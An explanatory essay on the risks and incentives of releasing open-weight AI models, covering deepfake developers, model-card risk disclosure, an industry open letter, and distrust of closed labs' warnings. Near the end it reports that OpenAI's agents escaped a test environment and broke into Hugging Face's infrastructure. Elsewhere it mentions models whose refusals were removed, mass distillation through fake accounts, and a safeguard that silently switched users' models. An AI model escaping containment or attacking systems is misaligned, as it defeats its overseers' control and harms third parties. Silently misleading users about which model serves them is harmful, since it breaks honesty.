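Stallman separately claims that licence restrictions achieve little. This claim does concern control, and it is partly a question of fact. Ehmke told Widder that companies and their lawyers "care very much about what a license says", which matched Widder's own experience with lawyers in technology companies. Restrictions might therefore deter companies while having almost no effect on anonymous users.

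Ehmke describes the openness argument as the view that access to the source code makes up for any imbalance of power, so a developer who chooses an approved licence has done enough. Openness can reduce the risk of hidden faults in the implementation, but it gives no reason to expect less deliberate misuse. It therefore does not show that the developer has done enough, unless hidden faults are the only harm a developer has to answer for.

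The claim that tools are neutral is about who is to blame for how they are used. Ehmke objects that the well-known comparison between technology and a hammer, which she traces to the philosopher Noam Chomsky, was about very general inventions such as the internet. Software for drone navigation or criminal sentencing has a narrower purpose, which its designers chose. Widder similarly argues that although a person can throw a gun or kill someone with a frisbee, a gun makes killing much easier than throwing, and a frisbee does the reverse.

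These replies show that design affects how much harm people do, which undermines the idea that a tool contributes nothing. They don't settle how much blame belongs to its maker. According to the University of Colorado Boulder's *Coraline Ada Ehmke, Ethical Open Source*, Ehmke also pointed out that killing someone with a hammer has consequences, but those normally fall on the killer and not the manufacturer, as defenders of neutrality would expect. A stronger reason to hold a developer partly responsible is that the developer could foresee the harm and could have made it harder to cause without much inconvenience to other users. Even if tools were neutral, that would show only that the blame lies elsewhere, and the risk could still be large.

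The argument that bothers Ehmke most is inevitability, which she considers a fallacy. Her example is a locksmith who agrees to a suspicious job because the customer would otherwise go to another locksmith. She says he behaves only as well as the least ethical person he can imagine. In *A Six-Month Retrospective on Ethical Open Source* (2020), she credits the idea for the parable to Edmund Berkeley, an early computing pioneer.

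The argument that someone else would do it anyway is a weak excuse, since most people would still blame the locksmith, but it could be correct as an estimate of marginal risk. If a locksmith next door really would open the safe within the hour, a refusal does almost nothing for its owner. Whether a developer is in that position depends on who else would publish a similar tool, how soon, and how good it would be. Widder replies that volunteers can slow a project by withholding their work, and participants themselves conceded that stopping would cause a delay. A delay has some value for the people abusers would have targeted in the meantime. Even if one release adds little risk because a similar one is inevitable, the total risk may not be small, and judging many successive releases this way leaves the problem of how to add up their risks.

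Several participants in the study made a more direct argument that the risk is small, which Ehmke does not list. They thought deepfakes were too poor to fool anyone, and that good ones took too much skill and expensive hardware for most people with bad intentions. This argument depended on the limits of the software at the time, and it would weaken as the project's leaders succeeded in making the results more realistic. The participants also overlooked that a crude fake could humiliate its victim even if nobody believed it. Some leaders argued that circulating more deepfakes would teach the public to distrust video, but the study does not test this.

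In conversation, people can treat support for one of these conclusions as support for another. Suppose someone on a forum asks whether a new uncensored model will help scammers. One person replies that adults may run whatever they like, another that nobody blames a toolmaker, and a third that a ban would fail. All three could be right and the model could still help thousands of scammers. But a reader who sees three confident replies and no estimate of the risk may conclude that it won't. Lee and colleagues found that members discussed regulation far more often than risk, which could make this mistake easier, though neither they nor Widder and colleagues tested whether it happens. People who fear release can make the same kind of mistake, moving from the severity of a harm to blaming the publisher, and then to confidence that a restriction would work.

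### From face-swapping to language models

Publishers of open-weight models lose control of their work just as the deepfake developers did. Widder still thinks removable restrictions help, because they act as a "speed bump" for people who can't program. On the Open Source Initiative's podcast, he said that stopping even 10% of harmful uses would matter to the women it spared. Such restrictions work best when each abuser has to remove them personally. If one skilled person publishes an unrestricted copy, everyone else only has to find it. Hugging Face already hosts thousands of abliterated language models, so any obstacle is now more likely to come from how hard the copies are to find, which depends partly on the sites that host them.

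Refusing to help abusers is also less effective for publishers of language models. The deepfake software took a lot of manual work to use, so a ban from the support forum hindered abusers. Running a compressed language model takes much less effort, and the model can answer many of the user's questions.

The strength of the argument that a release is inevitable also depends on who is publishing. The argument has some merit for a hobbyist who uploads one more uncensored version of a popular model, since others have already done the same. It is weaker for a company that spends heavily to train a model more capable than any other open one, because far fewer rivals could release an equivalent. The deepfake developers were closer to the hobbyist, because the basic algorithm was already widely available before their project began.

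Language models fit the hammer comparison better than face-swapping software does, because people use them for programming, translation, medical notes and many other jobs. Ehmke's point about narrow tools therefore applies mainly to derivative models that someone has trained for a harmful purpose. The breadth of language models also makes Stallman's advice to leave out unwanted functions harder to follow. A programmer can decide not to write a feature, but a model learns its abilities from large amounts of text, and knowledge that helps a biology student may also help someone trying to make a weapon.

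The harms from deepfakes and language models differ in visibility and scale. A deepfake has an identifiable victim and often appears online, where researchers can count it. A fraudulent email written with a local model usually looks like any other, so the model's publisher may never hear of it. The worst outcomes safety researchers fear from language models, such as help with biological weapons, could kill many people at once. Eleven interviews about face-swapping cannot show whether those fears are justified, but they suggest how a developer who shared them might still conclude that nothing could be done.

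## What contributors, companies and platforms gain from release

The deepfake developers' belief that misuse was impossible to prevent does not explain why they wanted to publish. People who publish models usually get something in return, such as a reputation, a better tool, or more demand for a product they sell. These gains might lead people to publish regardless of how risky they think a release is, or they might make the release look safer to those who profit from it. There is good evidence that gains affect what developers publish and document, but much less evidence that they affect what developers believe.

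### Why individuals give models away

In *Some Simple Economics of Open Source* (2002), Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole argued that skilled programmers who work unpaid are often rewarded later with job offers, access to investors and the respect of other programmers. They expected this incentive, which economists call signalling, to be strongest when the right audience can see the work, when effort greatly affects how well the work performs, and when that performance reveals the programmer's talent.

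A high place on a public leaderboard does more for a developer's reputation than a paragraph about possible misuse. Few people read such paragraphs, they don't raise the model's score, and a long list of dangers may put users off. Developers who cared only about their reputation would work on the score and neglect the warnings, even if they thought the dangers were serious.

In *Democratizing Innovation* (2005), MIT innovation researcher Eric von Hippel gives a reason to publish that doesn't depend on having an audience. He describes people who build or modify products for their own use, from surgical equipment to kite-surfing gear, because no manufacturer sells quite what they need. Many then share their designs freely because they never planned to sell them and other users may improve them. A hobbyist who compresses a model to fit a home graphics card is in the same position, since the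 work is already done and uploading the file takes little effort.

Neither account requires the publisher to think that misuse is rare, because the harm falls mostly on people who have no part in the decision, which economists call an external cost. If an upload earns its maker some admiration and later helps a scammer empty a stranger's bank account, the maker still benefits overall.

### Motives in 14 language-model projects

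Linåker, Osborne and colleagues interviewed 17 developers from 14 open language-model projects for *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025). The projects ranged from Meta's Llama to Masakhane, a volunteer network for African languages. The researchers looked for mature projects and started from heavily downloaded models, so their sample represents established teams better than hobbyists. One of the four researchers works at Hugging Face, which runs one of the projects and coordinated another.

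Several interviewees had needs that large companies had neglected, much as von Hippel would expect. A Thai team wanted a model that understood the nuances of its language and culture. A member of Masakhane said that African researchers often had to pay for datasets collected in Africa, so the network built its own. Others felt an obligation to the public. The National Library of Norway publishes whatever it is allowed to because the government pays for its work, and a researcher at Germany's Fraunhofer institute gave the same reason for releasing a model trained with 800,000 hours of publicly funded computing.

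Developers also cite reputation as a reason to release models. A participant in BigScience, a volunteer project with more than 1,000 contributors, said that groups release models "to get recognition and to shape the narrative" about who does the best work. A developer at SCB 10X, the innovation arm of a Thai bank, said that if a model stays private, "no one will know how good your model is." The Chinese research institute BAAI uses open publication to attract people who might otherwise work in industry, and academics publish openly partly because it brings them citations.

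Linåker and colleagues sort interviewees' motives into social, economic and technological ones. The study can't show how much each motive matters, because interviewees like to mention public spirit. None of the motives is a judgment that the release is safe, though this may only be because the researchers asked why people collaborate. Still, a team could publish for all these reasons without having considered misuse.

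### Image-model creators and responsibility tools

Hobbyists who make image models have more reason to think about misuse. For *Policy or Community?*, Kang, Lin and Hwang (2026) interviewed 19 people in the United States who had retrained existing image generators and shared the results. Seventeen had other full-time jobs, such as hair designer and physiotherapist. Most released their models on Civitai, Hugging Face or private servers on the chat service Discord.

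The researchers showed each participant mock-ups of two tools meant to make AI-generated content more transparent. With one, creators would disclose a model's sources and any safety checks. The other would give each generated image a marker that leads back to the model. Participants also saw other uses for the tools. Eight thought the disclosure tool could help them control what people did with a model after release, or make clear that a misuse was not their fault. One of them said it would "protect my reputation." Some saw the image marker as a logo that would bring them followers, while others worried that it would spoil the pictures. These reactions to mock-ups are weaker evidence than a record of how creators use such tools, though some participants already asked users to credit them or add a watermark.

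Audiences also influence what creators make. One participant said that sexually offensive models keep appearing because people want them, and that "ethics are boring." The rules in participants' own Discord groups were mostly about giving credit and not copying other members' models. Some groups would expel members for breaking them, and one participant said nobody serious about the work would risk being flagged. The same groups did not strictly enforce rules against explicitly harmful models unless a member was harmed. They could evidently police behaviour when they wanted to, which weakens the claim that volunteer communities cannot restrain anyone.

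All 19 participants still recognised that models for making sexual images of children, or realistic images of identifiable people, cause further harm once they are public. Twelve wanted platforms to ban models capable of serious harm. The other seven had reservations about strict policies, mainly because they couldn't be sure that a model built on other people's work was safe. Participants may have overstated their agreement, since Kang and colleagues noticed people in pilot interviews giving answers that would sound responsible, though they changed their questions to reduce this.

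Personal gain can also be a reason to publish less. Creators who want credit dislike copies, and six participants shared models only with small, trusted groups. Several hoped that legal ownership would let them earn money each time somebody used their model. Charging per use is hard to reconcile with Freedom 0, and it would give creators a financial reason to track users.

### Leaderboards and missing warnings

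Most models on Hugging Face come with a model card, a page describing what the model does, how well it performs and what could go wrong. *Responsible AI in the OSS* (Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues, 2025) examined 456,545 ready-to-use models from June 2024 (OSS stands for open-source software). Only 15.9% had documentation of how the developer had evaluated them, and 2.2% had documentation of risks.

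*RiskRAG* (2025) counted about 450,000 model cards, of which 64,000 had a section on risks. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) examined those sections and found that about 85% contained no real information. In 52,983 cases, the developer had left the template's request for details unanswered. That leaves 9,668 cards with information about risk, or about 2% of the total, and only 2,672 after removing duplicates.

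In a snapshot of cards up to 2022, only 367 of 4,546 risk sections were empty. Developers may have become less careful since then, but a likelier reason for later blanks is that the template spread to many people who never edited it. A blank section is weak evidence of its author's beliefs, because some developers may have thought there was nothing to warn about and others probably never looked. In the *RiskRAG* study, developers said they concentrated on the technical parts of a model card and often overlooked risks, but they found the examples of risk that the researchers showed them enlightening. This suggests inattention more than a settled belief that models are harmless. According to an internal Hugging Face study that Chakraborti and colleagues cite, users also found the risk section the longest and hardest part of the card.

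To test whether competition affects disclosure, Chakraborti and colleagues compared 7,902 models that had enough information for comparison and met the Open Source Initiative's and the Free Software Foundation's standards for openness. Developers who reported evaluations were much more likely to describe risks as well, even after the researchers controlled for other differences between projects. Testing a model therefore doesn't generally keep developers from thinking about its dangers.

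The result was different among 789 models that competed on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked language models by test scores from May 2023 to June 2024. Developers of higher-scoring models were less likely to document their models' risks. Chakraborti and colleagues had thought that skilled developers might be more thorough about both performance and risk documentation, and they attribute the opposite result to a tension created by performance incentives.

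Lerner and Tirole's theory of signalling would predict this pattern, but the pattern doesn't prove that competition caused developers to leave out risk documentation. Developers choose whether to compete, and those who aim for the top of a ranking may care less about documentation to begin with. Some may also test for risks without publishing the results. Developers may also have an incentive to document their models, since Chakraborti and colleagues cite research suggesting that thorough documentation can make a model more popular. The figures are also from 2024, when Hugging Face hosted less than a quarter as many models as it does now.

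### Free models that sell something else

Companies spend far more than hobbyists on the models they publish, so they need a larger return. Many get it from complements, which are products that people use together, such as printers and ink. When one becomes cheaper, people buy more of the other. Suppose an AI task needs both a model and computing time, and a business would pay at most $100 to have it done. If access to the model costs $60, the business will pay no more than $40 for the computing. If the model is free, the seller of computing could charge up to $100. Businesses that value the task at only $50 may also become customers.

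Nvidia sells AI chips, and its CEO, Jensen Huang, calls it the largest contributor of open models and data to Hugging Face, with more than 500 models and 250 datasets. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia acquires Hugging Face for $12.93 billion* explains that Nvidia already has most of the AI hardware market and wants that market to grow. Closed labs also buy its chips, so Nvidia doesn't need open models to beat closed ones. But thousands of small customers are presumably better for Nvidia than a few giants that can negotiate prices or design their own chips.

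Meta sells advertising, so giving Llama away did not undercut its main business. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, described Llama as an ecosystem in which "the more people who are using it, the more the flywheel will spin", meaning that wide use improves the model. A Meta employee told Linåker and colleagues that the company promotes Llama for other firms' devices, from phones to medical equipment. Meta also kept some control through its licence, which requires modified models to carry the Llama name and the largest users to get special permission. An engineer at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, said he could not apply for the licence because he was in mainland China.

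Alibaba publishes the Qwen models and sells cloud computing that customers can use to run them. Publishing the weights may also win over foreign businesses that wouldn't send their data to a Chinese company's servers, though those that run the models on their own machines don't have to pay Alibaba. Ant Group's engineer said companies contribute to open projects to become famous and hope for a mention in the next release.

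In a leaked memo that Linåker and colleagues quote, Google developers warned that the company had "no moat" against open source and suggested that it try to own the ecosystem.

Under each of these strategies, restrictions would cost the companies money, so they have a reason to argue publicly against restrictions whether or not they believe release is safe.

### The letter of July 2026

The companies made that argument in an open letter dated July 24, 2026. The original version, NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), had 25 signatories, including Meta, Microsoft, IBM, Dell, Hugging Face and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Microsoft's copy, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), had about 270 signatories by August, including Google, Amazon, OpenAI and SpaceX but not Anthropic. Huang, who says he co-wrote the letter, shared it in his first post on X,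 according to Lilly.

The signatories make several economic arguments:

- Businesses and universities can build on open models without training their own or paying the highest prices for routine work.
- Competition between many developers lowers costs and spreads the gains.
- Customers keep control of their data and avoid depending on one supplier.

They also argue that openness improves security because defenders need models as capable as those attackers use, and because outsiders can look for flaws in a model they can download. They say a few closed models would be single points of failure. Hugging Face used open models to investigate the attack on its servers, which supports the point about defenders.

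The signatories concede more about risk than many hobbyists do. They accept that a developer loses control of released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But the only misuse they describe is cyberattack. They don't mention biological weapons, fraud, sexual images of real people, or how easily users can remove refusals. They compare open weights to open-source software, in which many people find and fix flaws. Openness helps with flaws but does little about deliberate misuse, as with the deepfake software.

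The signatories also want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms." This is a sensible defence against rules based on speculation, but it favours publishers, because regulators would have to wait for evidence that is hard to collect when weights are open. Waiting is much more reasonable for fraud or spam than for a harm that could kill many people at once.

Most signatories stand to gain if policymakers agree. Dell sells servers, while Microsoft, Amazon and Google rent out computing power. Investors such as Andreessen Horowitz own stakes in startups that would pay less for AI, and firms such as Mistral and Arcee AI publish open models themselves. The August list also includes companies whose products hobbyists use, such as Unsloth, Ollama and LM Studio. The last two make programs for running models locally. Stack Overflow signed a year after publishing its survey of programmers'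 opinions on open-source AI.

OpenAI and Google sell access to closed models, so they lose something when open models compete with them. That makes their signatures a little more surprising than Nvidia's, but the letter does not oblige anyone to publish anything, and both companies had already released open-weight models. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, has less to sell, and one of its members told Linåker and colleagues that the group wasn't concerned with making others depend on it.

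### What closed labs gain from restrictions

A closed lab has the opposite interest. If customers can download a free model that is nearly as good, the lab can't charge much for its own. Some safety rules would remove this competition. For example, a law might require developers to monitor how people use their models and to withdraw any that proved dangerous. A closed lab could comply at moderate cost, but a developer that publishes its weights could not comply at all. The lab would benefit from the law whether its staff supported it out of fear, greed or both.

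Warnings can also be good advertising, since a model that sounds too dangerous to publish also sounds powerful. Safety researchers at these companies have a personal interest in other people taking the danger seriously, because their jobs and standing partly depend on it. So do some researchers at non-profit institutes that rely on donors who worry about AI.

Commercial interests also clash directly over distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. The letter's signatories defend it as a widely used technique and ask policymakers not to impose sweeping restrictions on it. A lab that has spent heavily on a closed model can lose much of its advantage if a competitor distils the model and publishes the result. The lab may sincerely object that distillation spreads dangerous abilities, but restricting it would also protect the lab's revenue.

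However, closed labs don't gain from every warning. Fear of AI in general can lead to rules that bind them too, and they have reason to play down the dangers of their own products. Amodei's opposition to a ban on open weights is also hard to explain by his company's narrow commercial interest. Self-interest predictably affects which dangers companies stress, giving closed labs reason to emphasize those of publishing weights and open-weight companies reason to emphasize those of a few firms controlling AI.

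### Hugging Face as a business

Hugging Face stores public models for free and earns money from paid accounts, services for companies and computing time. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) mentions a $235 million investment in the company that year by Google, Amazon, Nvidia and others. At the time, the site hosted about 300,000 models, a tenth of today's number.

In 2025 Clément Delangue turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia that would have valued Hugging Face at $7 billion, according to Lilly. On September 3, 2026, Nvidia announced that it had agreed to buy the company for $12.93 billion. Huang says Delangue approached him, and promises that Hugging Face will accept models from every developer, support other companies' chips and clouds, and never require Nvidia hardware. Regulators had not yet cleared the agreement when the companies announced it.

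Selling to the dominant chip company looks inconsistent with Delangue's fear of concentrated power. He may trust Nvidia's promises, or think that a site with a rich owner can better compete with closed labs. Outsiders can't tell which, but the promises will be easier to judge after a few years. He had earlier refused Nvidia's money, which suggests that his fear was sincere.

Hugging Face is valuable because people upload to it and download from it, so it has reason to avoid rules that drive them away. A participant in Kang and colleagues' study said that creators are "very sensitive to any new policies" and take them personally. But more than 200,000 companies also use Hugging Face, and a scandal over harmful models could frighten them off or attract regulators. Several participants in the same study expected strict moderation to bring in more users. Content rules are therefore compatible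 with Hugging Face's financial interest, though it may prefer rules that remove a few notorious models and leave the rest alone.

The site also influences what developers compete for by displaying each model's downloads over the last 30 days and its number of likes. Linåker and colleagues used downloads to find active projects because likes accumulate over the years and favour old models. Since most models attract few downloads, a popular one stands out. Developers can see a model's popularity rise from day to day, but the page doesn't show whether anyone has misused it or been hurt by it.

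### From gain to belief

People who profit from releasing a model could know that it is dangerous and publish it anyway, so showing that profit reinforces the low-risk judgment would require evidence that it changes what they believe. The best evidence that interests can change beliefs comes from the bargaining experiments that Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein describe in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (1997).

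In one experiment, researchers gave pairs of participants the documents from a lawsuit in which an injured motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000. One participant played the motorcyclist and the other the driver. Before negotiating, each privately predicted how much a real judge had awarded, and earned a bonus if the guess was close. The pair then tried to agree on a settlement, and lost more money the longer they took.

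Both sides read the same documents, but those playing the motorcyclist predicted awards about $18,500 higher on average than those playing the driver, and 28% of pairs failed to settle. Among pairs who learned their roles only after reading the documents, the gap was about $6,900 and only 6% failed to settle.

Since the researchers assigned the roles at random, the participants' prior opinions can't explain the difference. Bluffing isn't a good explanation either, because the predictions were private and participants were paid for accuracy. The smaller gap among people who learned their roles late suggests that the bias mostly arises while people take in the evidence. A participant who already knows which side to favour probably notices and remembers the parts that help that side.

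Many people have a stake in open or closed models before they study the evidence on release risk. A developer may have published several models, or joined an open-weight company, before reading any studies of misuse. A researcher may likewise have joined a closed lab before looking closely at the benefits of openness. The experiments suggest that both would, in good faith, misjudge the evidence in their own favor.

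Babcock and Loewenstein also studied professional negotiators. With a colleague, they asked teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania which other districts were comparable to their own, since both sides use such comparisons to argue about pay. The districts that unions named paid teachers about $700 a year more on average than the districts that school boards named. People arguing about marginal risk also have to choose a comparison. Someone who gains from release might compare a new open model with the models and search engines that criminals already have, while someone who gains from restriction might compare it with a closed model whose safeguards are working. Either comparison can be correct for some questions, so people can reach a convenient answer without lying.

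These results come from people arguing about money, so applying them to AI requires care. The experimental lawsuit lasted less than an afternoon and had small stakes. In real life people also choose their side, so someone may work on open models because they already thought release was safe. This selection would produce the same match between interest and opinion. The bias also depends on some ambiguity, which may be why Kang and colleagues' participants still agreed about sexual images of children, even though they had plenty to gain. It is far less obvious whether a language model would help someone build a weapon, so self-interest can influence people's answers more.

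Linåker and colleagues studied why people publish, and Chakraborti and colleagues counted what developers wrote down, but neither measured how a developer's estimate of the danger changed after a successful release. The drop in disclosure among high scorers therefore describes only their documents, and any effect of profit on publishers' beliefs is inferred from lawsuits and salary negotiations. A closer test would randomly assign people to act as a model's publisher or as someone its users might harm, give everyone the same evidence, and ask how much damage the release would do.

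Babcock and Loewenstein found a way to reduce the bias. Warning participants about it made no difference, because they assumed it affected only their opponents. But when they had to list the weaknesses in their own case before negotiating, the gap in predictions shrank sharply, and only 4% of pairs failed to settle, compared with 35% of pairs who skipped the exercise. The risk section of a model card, which nearly all developers leave blank or omit, asks them to do something similar for their own model. If the exercise works on developers as it did on the participants, filling in the section could change their own opinion as well as inform users.

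## Distrust of closed labs and their warnings

The negotiators Babcock and Loewenstein studied thought that only their opponents were biased. Some people who work with open-weight models judge closed labs more harshly, assuming that they exaggerate the danger of AI on purpose to protect their sales. This is source discounting, which means giving a warning less weight because the person who gives it would gain from being believed. Most of us do the same when a mechanic recommends an expensive repair. How heavily to discount a warning depends on how often its source has raised false alarms, and the usual example of a false alarm from an AI lab dates from 2019.

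### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights that could continue a prompt for a page or more. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained that OpenAI would publish only a much smaller version, because people might use the full model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others or automate spam and abuse. OpenAI wasn't sure the decision was right and knew that some other researchers could build an equivalent. It hoped that withholding the model would limit how many groups did so at first and give the field time to discuss what to publish.

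Journalists soon reported that AI research had become "too dangerous to release", a phrase that does not appear in OpenAI's announcement. In The Gradient's *OpenAI*, an open letter asking the company to publish the model, the researcher Hugh Zhang distinguished destructive technologies, such as chemical weapons, from deceptive ones, such as photo editing. He thought only destructive technologies called for secrecy, because deception loses most of its power once the public knows it is possible. He also pointed out that OpenAI's showcase story gave its unicorns one horn in one sentence and four in the next. But he praised the company for raising the question, and thought a short delay before publication could sometimes be sensible. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* argued against release because fake media had never been so easy to make and people had never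 relied so heavily on social media for the truth. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, recalls that some critics suspected a publicity stunt.

OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 every few months and studied the effects of each. Before it released the largest, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues at Brown University published their own replication, *OpenGPT-2*, partly to show that OpenAI's strategy wrongly assumed the model was hard to replicate. In November 2019 OpenAI published the full model and reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Its partners had shown that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda, but survey respondents found the full model's text only slightly more credible than that of the next size down, at 6.91 against 6.72 out of 10. OpenAI conceded that it could not know of every threat. Peter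 Eckersley of the Partnership on AI, an industry and research group, told MIT Technology Review that the staged release was "a useful experiment", while other researchers thought the replications had made it pointless.

By 2025 OpenAI was itself citing GPT-2 as an example of "outsized caution", which it attributed to an old assumption that human-level AI would arrive in one sudden leap. According to Nolan, Miles Brundage, who had helped plan the release and had since left the company, said that nobody had based the decision on that assumption and that many security experts had thanked OpenAI at the time. He feared that the company was now treating concerns as alarmist unless there was overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

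No recorded wave of machine-written disinformation followed the release of the full GPT-2, so releasing it probably carried little risk. This counts against OpenAI's judgment, but not heavily, since its researchers had described possible misuse without predicting how much there would be, and the delay lasted only nine months. The lack of a recorded wave is weaker evidence about later models, because OpenAI expected misuse to become more likely as generated text became more reliable, and the text has become far more reliable since.

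OpenAI's later decisions made a commercial explanation more plausible. Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, notes that OpenAI published its first GPT model openly but kept the weights of GPT-3 and its main successors private, and that some observers linked this secrecy to the models becoming economically useful. OpenAI withheld the models it could sell even though it had released an earlier one it called risky. The later models were also more capable, though, so a sincerely worried company might have done the same.

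GPT-2 came up again in spring 2026, when Anthropic limited its Claude Mythos Preview model to organisations that would use it to defend software. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Gary Marcus pointed out that Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, who co-wrote the GPT-2 announcement, had moved to Anthropic, and accused them of repeating an old routine. He complained that Anthropic had then added some guardrails and sold the model to anyone who would pay. Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology, does not champion open models. He has called regulating them the most important unresolved issue in the short term, so distrust of the labs' warnings evidently extends beyond people who want weights published.

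OpenAI and Anthropic based their warnings on very different evidence. OpenAI had shown hand-picked samples of text. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. In one test the model wrote 181 working exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw, while its predecessor wrote two. These are Anthropic's own figures, but a program's maintainers can check a reported bug without having to trust the company. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* quotes the developer Simon Willison, who called such announcements "a great way to build buzz" but expected that the caution was warranted this time. The Decoder also reported at the outset that Anthropic planned a wider release once it had developed safeguards, so the later sale did not contradict the warning.

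### Licences for the most powerful models

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed to a Senate committee that an American or global agency license the most powerful AI systems (PBS, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies before Senate Judiciary Committee*, 2023). Critics saw this as an attempt at regulatory capture. According to a commentary on the economics site Econlib, a company can protect its profits by improving its product every year, which is expensive, or by having the government reduce the number of competitors.

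Altman answered that "regulatory capture is bad" and that rules should apply only above a capability threshold, leaving most open models and small startups alone. OpenAI also wrote that open-source projects below the threshold should not face burdens such as licences and audits. Hedger, a critic quoted in Mammoth Times, argued that even if Altman's intentions were "purely noble", large firms could afford to comply with a licensing regime and smaller ones would fall behind.

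Andrew Ng co-founded Google's AI research team, Google Brain. In October 2023, Business Insider reported his claim that large companies were "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction" because they would rather not compete with open source.

Neither Hedger's argument about who would benefit from a rule nor Ng's argument about why companies talk of danger shows that the danger isn't real. That year Altman, Amodei and the head of Google DeepMind had signed a statement comparing the risks of AI with those of pandemics and nuclear war. A wish to avoid competition could explain their signatures, but not those of academics who also signed and had no product to protect.

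Altman's threshold was less reassuring to open developers than it may have sounded, because open-weight models keep improving and would eventually cross it if it stayed fixed. Whether covering those models would be a flaw in the rule or its purpose depends on how dangerous models above the threshold are.

In May 2025, with another party in power, Altman told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous" (Tech Brew, 2025). People who thought his earlier proposal was a tactic could take the reversal as confirmation, although he was also giving up the barrier to rivals that he had supposedly wanted. The change is a good reason to be wary of his policy statements, but it doesn't show which theory about them is correct.

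Not all prominent people at closed labs favour strong regulation. According to Willison (2024), Jack Clark, by then at Anthropic, wrote in 2024 that governments rarely give back power, so people should be "extremely cautious" in assigning it. He still stood by a milder recommendation from the GPT-2 announcement, that governments should monitor the spread and capabilities of AI.

### SB 1047

In 2024, California's SB 1047 became a specific target of these suspicions. The r/LocalLLaMA members whom Lee and colleagues studied were right to object to its "kill switch" requirement, because nobody can shut down a copy of a model on a stranger's computer.

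State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, answered this objection by amending it. Under the final version, a developer would have had to shut down only the copies of a model it still controlled, not weights that people had downloaded. The bill applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train, which excluded anything a hobbyist could build. Anyone else who spent $10 million or more on further training would have become responsible for the result.

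Open-weight developers still had a serious objection to the amended bill. They would have had to take reasonable care that their models, and the cheaper derivatives others made from them, did not enable mass casualties or comparable damage. A closed lab could cite its filters and its power to suspend accounts. But users can remove the safeguards trained into a model with published weights, so its developer would have had to show that the model was safe without them. Much of the disagreement is about whether this is unfair to open models or simply a consequence of publishing weights.

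The companies' positions on the bill did not fit the capture theory. OpenAI opposed it, as did Meta, which was publishing its Llama models. After the amendments, Anthropic judged that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Closed labs have their own reasons to dislike safety rules, so OpenAI's opposition does not prove that it was acting on principle. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

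Lee and colleagues collected comments up to January 2025 but do not say how many concerned the original text and how many the amended one. Members may have been criticising a duty that the amended text had already dropped, or remembering the version that first alarmed them.

### Accusations of distillation

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of "industrial-scale distillation attacks". According to AI Signal (2026), a digest of popular discussions about AI, the alleged attacks involved 24,000 fake accounts and more than 16 million exchanges with Anthropic's Claude models. DeepSeek allegedly asked Claude to explain its reasoning step by step and to produce politically sensitive material that would help DeepSeek train a model to censor.

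A thread on r/LocalLLaMA about Anthropic's accusation that Chinese firms had distilled Claude scored 4,227, and several other threads questioned Anthropic's motives. In one, which scored 617, a member argued that the company didn't care about distillation and wanted to persuade investors and the American government that Chinese models succeed only by stealing. The member noted that the Chinese firms had paid for their use of Claude and that distillation is common in the industry. In another, which scored 506, a member described Anthropic's ability to trace the accounts as surveillance and a reason to use only local models. Members disagreed about whether training on answers one has paid for counts as theft.

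Reddit scores reflect which threads people noticed and liked, but not which arguments they accepted. In the summaries, members mainly complain about why Anthropic published its accusation. Someone could believe every detail about the fake accounts and still regard the publication as lobbying. The complaint about surveillance depends on the accusation being largely true, because a company that could not trace the accounts would pose less of a threat to privacy.

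Members had better grounds for distrust in other cases, where Anthropic admitted fault. In April 2026 the company described problems that had made its hosted models perform worse, including changes to how much reasoning they did. A thread presenting this as proof that local models are important scored 1,264 on r/LocalLLaMA. When Anthropic launched its Fable 5 model, it switched users to an older model if their requests seemed risky, and told them about the switch unless the system suspected distillation. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* reports that AI researchers saw the silent switching as misleading users and hampering open-source research. Anthropic apologised and changed the safeguard.

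These incidents are reasonable evidence about how candid Anthropic is with its customers when it has a commercial interest, though they don't show whether open weights are dangerous. A customer who was switched to a weaker model without being told would be right to ask for evidence beyond the company's word the next time it warned about a rival.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* reports that in the summer of 2026 OpenAI's agents, models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. On July 21 OpenAI admitted that a combination of its models had compromised the site's infrastructure, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that presses the company to keep to its charitable mission.

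Safeguards on advanced closed models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable, blocked Hugging Face's staff from reverse engineering (taking a program apart to see how it works). The staff then investigated with open-weight models.

Advocates of open models used the episode to support their position, because a closed lab's system had carried out the attack and another closed lab's filters had hindered the defence. According to Cybernews, Philip Rathle, the technology chief of the software company Neo4j, cited it as evidence that open models matter for cyber defence. The companies behind the July 2026 letter on open weights, published three days after OpenAI's admission, made the same case.

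Hugging Face's experience is good evidence for that claim, because the company needed help immediately and got it from a model it could run itself. A closed lab could offer some of the same help by lifting its filters for vetted users, and Anthropic had announced a "Cyber Verification Program" of this kind in the spring. But a company under attack may not have time to apply, and it may not want to send details of the breach to an outside firm.

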